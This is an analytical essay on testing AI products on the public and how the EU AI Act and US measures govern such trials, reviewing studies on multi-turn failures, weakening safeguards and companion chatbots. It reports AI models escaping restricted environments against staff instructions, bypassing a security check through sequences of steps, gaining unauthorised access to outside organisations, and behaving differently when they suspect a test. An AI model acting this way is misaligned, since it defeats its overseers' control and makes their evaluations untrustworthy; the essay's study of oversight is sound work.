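Testers have little time to learn from early users when a product grows quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced the company's personal AI agent on 8 September 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October, an average of about 230,000 a day.

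Not everyone with a Muse account uses it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that, some weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week. At that rate, Muse accumulates as many user-weeks in about three hours as the six-month therapy-chatbot test did in total (52,000). Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts the company was building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years.

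The number of possible pairs of agents grows even faster. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about 2 million for 2,000 agents and 50 trillion for 10 million. A test with 2,000 of the eventual 10 million agents would therefore include one in 5,000 of the agents but only one in 25 million of the possible pairs. Most pairs will never interact, but some will, because people connect Muse to their email and calendars and let it buy things for them. A test that gives each subject their own agent may contain hardly any of these interactions.

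Releasing a product and watching it closely can still work when a fault is obvious and the firm can withdraw the new version. OpenAI took about five days to release its sycophantic model, recognise the problem and restore the old one. At Muse's average rate of growth, more than a million people would open accounts in that many days.

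## Failures that build up over long use

Watching early users closely catches faults that appear early. Other faults develop over a long conversation, over several days of work by an AI agent that keeps a record of what it has done, or over months of use by the same person. A six-month test can include thousands of long conversations and many agent runs, but it cannot detect faults that appear only after someone has used the product for more than six months.

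### One long conversation

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse language models do when this happens. They took 600 tasks that each fitted into one message, such as a school maths problem about a boy making snowballs, and split each task into pieces. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long the boy needs, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour and how many melt. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

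On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. They kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording was not the main cause. Most of the loss came from unreliability. A model's better attempts at a task scored 16% lower, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to guess the missing facts, answer too soon and then build on the guess.

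Scores fell as soon as the researchers split a task across two messages, and splitting it further made little difference. The drop therefore had little to do with the length of the conversation, and a developer can look for this fault before recruiting any test subjects.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. When Laban's team repeated the experiment in February 2026, the average drop had shrunk to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the simulated user more demanding by having it add details, correct them and switch between related tasks over seven messages. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the 2025 tasks and ran them on eight models.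 The table shows scores for tasks given in one message and for the same tasks spread over several.

| Study | Model | Coding | Maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi | GPT-4.1 | 97% to 73% | 92% to 71% | 93% to 46% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86% to 80% | 99% to 80.5% | 80% to 71% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% to 93% | 95% to 77% | 94% to 43% |

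GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna are the best pair to compare because they worked on versions of the same tasks. Between the two, the loss almost disappeared in coding, shrank slightly in maths and did not shrink in database queries. The database result may be partly an artefact, because five of the eight models Chen and colleagues examined got either 45 or 46 of the 107 split database tasks right. Such similar scores would be an odd coincidence unless something about the tasks or the marking limited them all.

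AI systems also make mistakes when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a customer buying four bags suggests two instead, then stays with four. Such rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by a further 8 percentage points on average, and the wrong answers often contained the rejected detail. A benefits chatbot could make the same kind of mistake with a claimant who wonders aloud about moving house and then decides against it.

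Part of the problem comes from the model's own earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations after replacing all earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Average scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But among 237 conversations chosen because they had gone wrong, replacing a single reply improved the result in 64%. Most replies therefore do no lasting harm, but one bad early reply can make the rest of the conversation worse.

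More conversation can also help. *UserSWE*, an October 2026 comparison of coding agents, measured how many tasks each agent had solved after each of the user's messages. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra was last through the third message and first by the eighth. Claude Fable 5.1 was well ahead on a separate set of one-message tasks, with 78.6%, but finished behind Claude Opus 5 on the main measure of the longer conversations. A buyer who relied on one-message scores could easily choose the wrong product.

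### When safeguards weaken

A chatbot can become dangerous to a suicidal user if its safeguards weaken during a long conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but eventually give an answer that broke its rules after many messages over a long period.

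OpenAI later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains on the company's own tests, with safe responses in long conversations improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting points, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and an authority would view those two products very differently.

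Outside researchers have also found that a safe first reply is weak evidence that later ones will be safe. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for unhealthy patterns in chatbots' behaviour, includes an experiment in which a simulated user continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges. In 46% of the cases where the first reply was acceptable, the chatbot broke the requirement being tested in one of the next three replies. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the figure may be lower today. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) similarly found that risk typically accumulated over several messages when nine chatbots talked to simulated vulnerable users.

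It is hard to tell when a conversation goes wrong. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, models averaged 0.685 on tasks with several messages and 0.742 on tasks with one, but the longer tasks may simply have been harder. The researchers tried to measure the decline message by message and gave up because the clinicians' labels for individual messages agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa for the final reply in the same conversations was 0.64.

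For the therapy-chatbot test, this suggests that clinicians should read the ends of the longest conversations as well as a random sample of messages. They can probably agree on whether the chatbot's final replies were safe, even if they cannot agree on where it first went wrong. They should also read a person's separate conversations together. OpenAI found that a request can look harmless in a new chat when the warning signs are in an earlier one, so ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on serious risks.

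### Months of use by one person

Effects on people's feelings and friendships are harder to study than safeguards, because researchers cannot simulate them with another AI model. The best-known trial, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

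The paper's first version reported small differences between the groups. For example, people using the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. In the revised abstract on MIT's website, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the conditions they assigned. This null result deserves more weight than the original differences, which newspapers and other researchers may still be quoting.

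People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. The first version gives these regression coefficients for daily time with the chatbot:

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Time with other people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

OpenAI described such correlations as not causal in its summary. Heavy use might make people lonelier, but people who are becoming lonelier also have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and topic, not the amount of use, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

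It also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight falls in loneliness and socialising across the conditions could each have been due to the time of year. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening passes that total on the third day.

A larger trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, comes closer to isolating the effect of the product's design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship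 with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

People liked the warm versions at first and then got used to them. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over time. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and was about 6 points higher with the warm ones. People also felt less and less understood. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

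Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the product more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. That may be right, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it could be an ordinary reaction to losing a pleasant routine. People assigned to emotional topics relied more on the model than those assigned to politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth, which is better evidence that something was still developing. Four weeks was too short to show whether that gap would have levelled off.

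*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) provides some favourable evidence. In its seven-day controlled experiment, talking to a companion made people less lonely. This is compatible with the Oxford results, since a week may be long enough to show the early appeal but too short to show later effects. It is also possible that companions help lonely people but do little for the general population that Kirk and colleagues recruited.

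The longest follow-up is the least conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the study did not assign people to use or avoid the service. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%, but that works only if they understood well enough why people dropped out of the study.

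Lawsuits over deaths give some indication of how long people had used a chatbot, but little else. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Matt and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, following extensive interactions with ChatGPT. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions a case involving Character.AI that reportedly developed over several months, and one in Belgium that involved six weeks of sustained conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. A legal complaint gives only one side's account, and these durations don't show that longer use contributed to a death. If they are roughly right, such a crisis could develop within a six-month test. The test would be more likely to miss it because such crises are rare than because six months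 is too short, and a responsible firm would look for earlier signs, such as weakening safeguards.

### Agents that run for days

An agent can take as many steps in a weekend as a chatbot user does in a year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on their internal chat. Contributors to the public project it was working on were asked to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

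In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own, but together they bypassed a security check. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It paused access, trained the model to retain instructions better, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When engineers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

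By 20 July, the company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It did not publish how many runs it had monitored, so the true rate of serious circumvention could still be substantial. The finding also covers only this model's internal use, not evaluations such as the hacking test in which OpenAI agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July.

This episode supports supervised testing. A small group of users under close observation found failures that laboratory tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model before giving it to anyone else. The episode also shows that supervision must cover whole sequences of actions, because an official who reviewed the model's actions one at a time would have approved some of the sequences that OpenAI most wanted to prevent.

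Errors can also accumulate in the documents an AI system edits. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026) summarises a Microsoft Research experiment in which 19 models edited documents repeatedly. After 20 edits, the best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average, though most models preserved Python code almost perfectly. The losses came mainly from rare, large failures, which short tests are likely to miss. If each edit has a 2% risk of a serious loss, a tester who checks one edit will find no such loss 98% of the time, but about a third of documents will have one within 20 edits.

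Memory that persists between tasks could carry mistakes even further. OpenAI's safety notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, which is good, but a wrong note could still influence later replies. How agents behave after months of accumulating such notes is much less clear, because the experiments here lasted hours or days.

A city testing a benefits agent could easily miss these failures. If the agent starts afresh with each of 2,000 claims, the test will contain no long runs, however many months it lasts. If the finished product will keep a shared record across thousands of claims, the test needs at least a few runs of that length, and someone needs to check at the end whether the agent still follows its original instructions.

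### What six or twelve months would show

Many failures that people describe as long-term would appear well within Article 60's limits:

| Failure | Would a test show it? | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when a user explains things bit by bit | Yes, within minutes | The same task in one message |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Yes, if clinicians read how those conversations end | The chatbot's own rules |
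| An agent that departs from its instructions | Yes, if the runs are as long as they will be after release | The instructions |
| Growing attachment to a chatbot | Probably, since signs appeared within four weeks | People using a less friendly version |
| Loneliness or loss of friends | Perhaps in six months, more likely in twelve | Similar people who do not use the product |
| Harm from a later update | Only if the update comes during the test | People still using the old version |

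When researchers study how chatbots affect feelings and friendships, comparing two versions of a chatbot is easier than keeping people away from chatbots altogether, but it cannot reveal a harm that both versions cause. The OpenAI and MIT trial had this weakness.

With a suitable comparison group, a test need not be enormous. For an average score, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

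n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, r is the correlation between a person's first and last scores, and d is the difference that the test should detect. The two constants mean the same as in the earlier formula for comparing rates. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77. If r is 0.8, a test with about 335 people per group could detect an average difference of 0.1 points. If the firm divided the 2,000 subjects in the therapy-chatbot test equally between the groups, the test could detect a difference of about 0.06 points.

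The difficulty is keeping participants in the test. The main Oxford trial retained 89% of its participants for four weeks. If the therapy-chatbot test lost people at the same rate, only 47% would be left after 26 weeks. That would still be enough to detect a difference of 0.1, as long as unhappy users did not leave sooner than others.

Updates cause a different problem, since a firm may not know that its product has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a 30-day experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 5 the same questions about American presidents every day. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, its answers were markedly more neutral. The share of actions it judged to have no material long-run effect rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. The answers returned to normal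 on 22 September. The researchers found no documented change to the model's standing instructions and do not know the cause.

A CV-ranking tool built on another company's model could change in a similar way for a week in the middle of a test. Applicants would then get different rankings depending on when they applied, and the firm might attribute the difference to the applicants. The firm could detect such a change with little effort by running the same 200 old CVs through the tool every morning, if it may lawfully use them.

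Planned updates involve a harder choice. If the firm keeps the same version throughout, its results may be out of date by launch. If it updates freely, it cannot tell whether a change in the sixth month came from long use or from the new version. The firm can repeat its experiments on mistakes within a conversation with each version. To measure effects that take months, it could move half the subjects to the new version and leave the rest on the old one until the test ends. The firm should describe this arrangement in the plan it submits for approval.

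## How general-purpose models are tried on the public, and which rules reach them

Many failures that appear only with many users, among groups of agents or after months of use involve general chatbots, companions and personal agents. Articles 60 and 61 apply only to high-risk systems, and these products usually fall outside that category. Suppose a start-up wants to try a companion chatbot, which offers its users conversation and friendship, on 5,000 adults for three months before launching it. The AI Act asks far less of this trial than of a standalone test of the CV-ranking tool:

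| | CV tool | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Official approval | Yes, or 30 days of silence | No |
| Subjects' consent | Yes | No |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six on notice | None |
| Registration | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | From the firm | Only from the developer of the underlying model, if that model may pose systemic risks |

The Act classifies systems by intended purpose, and Annex III does not list companionship, even though the companion could well do more harm to a lonely user than one bad ranking does to a job applicant. Annex III does list emotion recognition based on biometric data, so a companion that infers its user's mood from her voice would probably be high-risk, while one that infers it from what she types would not.

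### When a general chatbot becomes high-risk

The European Commission's draft guidelines would bring more general assistants under the high-risk rules. If a company presents a chatbot as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot would count as high-risk because its intended purpose would include those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Any capable assistant can rank CVs, which is a high-risk use, so a company that advertises one for "every task at work" would need approval and consent to test it on the public outside a sandbox.

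The company could avoid this by excluding hiring, exam-marking and the other listed uses in all its documents and keeping its marketing consistent with those exclusions. An employer that still used the chatbot to rank applicants would change the chatbot's purpose and take on a provider's duties.

The guidelines are a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission's reading makes sense for an assistant marketed to personnel departments. But if it covers every chatbot with loosely written terms, it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that the high-risk category is limited. It also does not help users of the companion, whose maker can truthfully say it offers only conversation.

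### What law governs the companion's trial?

Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 25, the exclusion for product research likewise does not affect the rules on sandboxes and real-world testing. Outside a sandbox, however, those rules cover only high-risk systems.

The trial is most naturally seen as a release. Under Article 3(57), a real-world test counts as a release unless it meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60, and Article 60 is not available for the companion. The start-up is supplying its product to 5,000 members of the public in the course of business, which counts even if the product is free.

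The start-up could reply that invited research participants are not a market, particularly if it only lends them phones for the trial. If that is right, it has released nothing and has even fewer duties, because most of the Act's duties begin with release. The start-up may sell the same chatbot to anyone without approval, so it would be absurd to forbid the trial, although a stricter lawyer might argue that Articles 57 and 60 are the only lawful routes to real-world testing.

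The start-up therefore gains little by calling its trial a test. If the trial is a release, the start-up must avoid the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as harmful manipulation. It must also tell users that they are talking to an AI system unless that is obvious.

Data-protection law has so far done more to restrain companion chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. But the authority intervened when Replika was already on sale, and data-protection law has no general procedure for approving chatbot trials.

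### What developers do instead

Developers of general-purpose models have their own ways of trying them out, most of which involve real people:

| Method | People exposed | Consent | Supervision | Placing on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's own staff | Staff, and outsiders whom the model's actions affect | Staff may have little choice, and outsiders have none | The developer | Disputed |
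| Preview for chosen partners | Partners' staff, and sometimes their customers | The partner agrees by contract | The developer and the partner | Probably, if a partner in the EU receives it commercially |
| Staged release by subscription tier | Subscribers, and the people they deal with | Subscribers accept the terms of service | The developer, with the AI Office able to investigate | Yes, from the first tier |
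| Split test on existing users | A random share of users | Usually only the general terms | The developer, with the AI Office able to investigate | Yes for a new model, probably not for an update |
| Replay of past conversations | Nobody talks to the new model | Depends on the users' data settings | The developer and data-protection authorities | No |

GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to the memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which examines whether the Act covers such internal use. The best argument that it does comes from the Act's definition of putting into service, which includes supply "for own use in the Union". If an American developer's engineers in Paris use its unreleased coding agent, the developer has arguably put the agent into service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the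 memorandum, therefore reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external.

The main counterargument is that the duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and the Act has no equivalent of "own use" for models. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition. Pistillo answers that staff usually use a system built around the model, and that under Recital 97 a model can count as placed on the market once its developer puts it into such a system. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also give use in internal processes as an example of placing on the market.

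Recital 97 has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises a company's meeting notes would probably qualify, but one that writes the code of the company's main product probably would not.

Pistillo's reading is persuasive for long-term everyday use. But as the memorandum acknowledges, if any use in a company's own business counts as "placing on the market", that term differs little from "putting into service". If the company's staff all work in San Francisco and nobody in the EU uses the model's output, the Act probably does not apply. The outsiders in the table are a concern in any case, because an OpenAI agent found a way out of its restricted environment during internal use and posted its results on a public website.

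Previews for partners are easier to classify. Supplying a single copy for use on the EU market can count as release, so a European bank that gets early access to a model under a commercial contract has probably received a released product. A public body that gets free access to check the model for dangers is a harder case. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Whether such access is supply "in the course of a commercial activity" depends on how broadly one reads the phrase.

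Staged release means giving a system to larger and larger groups of users, with a decision before each step. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, for subscribers on its more expensive plans in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts a user connects. In the EU, such a product counts as released once the first tier of users gets it. The Act does not require a company to wait before opening the next tier, or to publish what it learned from the previous one.

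Even so, the early months can produce a lot of evidence. If 100,000 people on the higher tiers used such an agent for twelve weeks and none suffered a ruinous purchase, that would be 1.2 million user-weeks without a case, about 23 times as many user-weeks as in the six-month test of the therapy chatbot. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.25 cases per 100,000 user-weeks, which would still allow 25 cases a week among 10 million users.

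That bound applies only if later subscribers resemble the early ones. People who pay a high price for a new agent may be more experienced, more likely to notice a mistaken order, and better able to afford the loss. A developer could reduce this difference by inviting a random sample of ordinary subscribers at each stage. Nobody selects the people who receive the agent's emails, and they have not agreed to take part.

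In a split test, the developer gives a new version to a random share of users and compares them with the rest, as OpenAI did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer later changes as the same model. Testing an update is therefore probably not a new release, but giving an entirely new model to even 1% of European users probably is. Users may not know that the version has changed, in which case they cannot refuse it.

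Random assignment avoids the bias of volunteer samples, which is a reason to keep split tests but does not justify leaving users uninformed. A developer could announce that it compares versions, offer an opt-out setting and exclude people under 18. Some users would opt out, but far fewer than would fail to return a consent form.

Replaying old conversations exposes nobody to the new model, although the developer still needs a legal basis for reusing chats about illness or marriage. Running a model on stored conversations in the developer's own computer system is hard to distinguish from ordinary laboratory work. A "silent" trial is harder to classify, because part of the system operates outside the laboratory. OwnYourAI describes a system that records live data in a hospital and sends them to the laboratory, where the output stays without anyone in the hospital seeing it. If the output cannot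 influence any doctor or patient, it seems reasonable to treat the trial as laboratory work, as long as data-protection law governs the recording.

### What developers of general-purpose models must do

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The most advanced models bring further duties because they may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists several such risks:

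- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI agents, a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined in 2025 and must show by other means that it meets the duties.

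A company that signed the chapter on safety and security must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. During development it can use lighter checks at points it has chosen in advance, such as when computing power increases or access widens. It must complete a full assessment before release, normally with independent outside evaluators. It must also give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, although the Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 working days for the full one.

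Under Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, the company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. "Use" could cover months of work with the model by the company's own staff. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval to launch.

After release, the company must monitor the model, update its report and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. The company can monitor the model through users' complaints, outside research and its own data.

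These duties are substantial, but they differ from those for a real-world test. The Code does not require a trial on people, a minimum number of users or anyone's consent to a staged release. It also focuses on large-scale dangers. A developer has to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but has no express duty to find out whether people who talk to it every evening see less of their friends. The Code's category of harmful manipulation could cover a model that deliberately makes users dependent, but it fits slow, unintended effects poorly.

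The start-up offering the companion has even fewer duties if it builds on another company's model. The model's developer assesses the systemic risks, usually without knowing how the start-up will present the companion or whom it will attract. The start-up knows both but does not have to assess those risks.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Detailed rules on these evaluations and fines have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

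According to Uuk (2026), the draft of those rules let the Commission ask for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and for the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission could also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal how officials were testing the model. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* makes seven recommendations, including longer evaluations for riskier models and access to a version without safeguards, which would show what the model can do if someone removes them.

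The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. Under the amended Act, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to preserve data. If the company obstructs them, they may charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If a company offers to change its practices, the Office can make that offer binding.

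A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the Irish authority complained in the first week of a three-month trial of a general-purpose chatbot, it might not get an answer until after the trial had ended. The Office can intervene sooner on its own initiative, but Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

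### Does the Act apply when a test escapes?

The first major dispute over these powers concerns laboratory tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting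 of its panel of 60 independent experts to discuss losses of control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

The AI Office may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that these could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has found that either company broke the Act.

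Whether the Act applies is contested. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

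The comparison explains why officials want to act, but it does not determine whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts tests based on when they take place, even if they have bad consequences. It does not exempt real-world testing, but that exception does not apply here because OpenAI intended its agents to stay isolated and was not testing them on the public. Even under Pistillo's broad reading, the Act does not cover testing before internal deployment.

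The Commission has a better argument if the models were already on sale or went on sale later. The duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including its development, so the AI Office could ask whether the developer assessed the risk of an escape before running the test. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Some of OpenAI's agents ran an unreleased model, which suggests that others ran released ones. Scannell's objection is much weaker for released models, but it remains strong for a model that a company never sells in the EU.

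If the courts agree with Scannell, a developer could run a dangerous test before the model went on sale, and the AI Act would not apply. California's Senate Bill 53 addresses this problem directly by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models, as Pistillo notes. A similar provision in the AI Act would be more reliable than an analogy with a virus.

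### Early access in the United States

The US federal government has tried to examine the most advanced models before the public gets them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let officials access a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

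The government's supporters can describe this as cooperation. Officials know classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a company doesn't, and a company may prefer to learn about a danger before launch. The order sets a 30-day limit, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models ended within three weeks. Export controls are a separate, much older power, so the government could have used them without any framework for early access.

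Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues, by contrast, that the arrangement amounts to a licensing system in practice. Now that the government has forced one company to withdraw its best products, others can hardly treat an official request as optional. A company that refused early access would risk an export order soon after launch.

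The second account explains the companies' incentives better, although one forced withdrawal and one limited release are too few to show that a system exists. A clearer test would be a company that refused access, launched a leading model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders also have little information to judge by, as the government was still withholding details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

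An EU authority also has thirty days to approve a standalone test. It works from published rules and a written plan, and may never see the system. American officials can examine the model, but companies do not know what result would lead to a restriction. The US government could publish its criteria without giving up much if the framework is voluntary. If it is a licensing system in practice, developers need those criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

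Experts can find out in 30 days whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but neither procedure is likely to reveal harms that take months of use to develop.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models often recognize a conversation as a possible test. If a model behaves better when this happens, the results will make it look safer than it is. Uuk cites this possibility as one reason evaluators need more time and more sophisticated methods.

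Realistic traffic may help because artificial tests contain clues that they are tests. A test of dishonesty might place a model in an imaginary company with an unguarded password and an obvious temptation. Real users make spelling mistakes, change the subject and upload the wrong file. A replayed conversation keeps those details, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. This works less well for agents, because a replay has to imitate websites and email accounts, and a missing page or an impossible date can reveal that they are fake.

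A developer can check whether the replay is realistic enough by comparing the model's behaviour in it with its behaviour after release. If the model misbehaves much more often with real users, it may have recognised the replay as a test. The comparison comes too late for the first users, but it helps the developer improve the test for the next model.

In supervised tests on volunteers, it is hard to keep mentions of the test out of the conversations. Participants in the therapy-chatbot test must know that they are taking part, and some will mention it to the chatbot. They might write that a clinician will read the conversation, or that the study ends on Friday. The firm can leave the test out of the chatbot's instructions, but it cannot reasonably forbid participants to mention it. It could compare conversations that mention the test with those that do not, as long as it accounts for other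 differences between the people who wrote them.

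## Permits and duties that grow with the number of users

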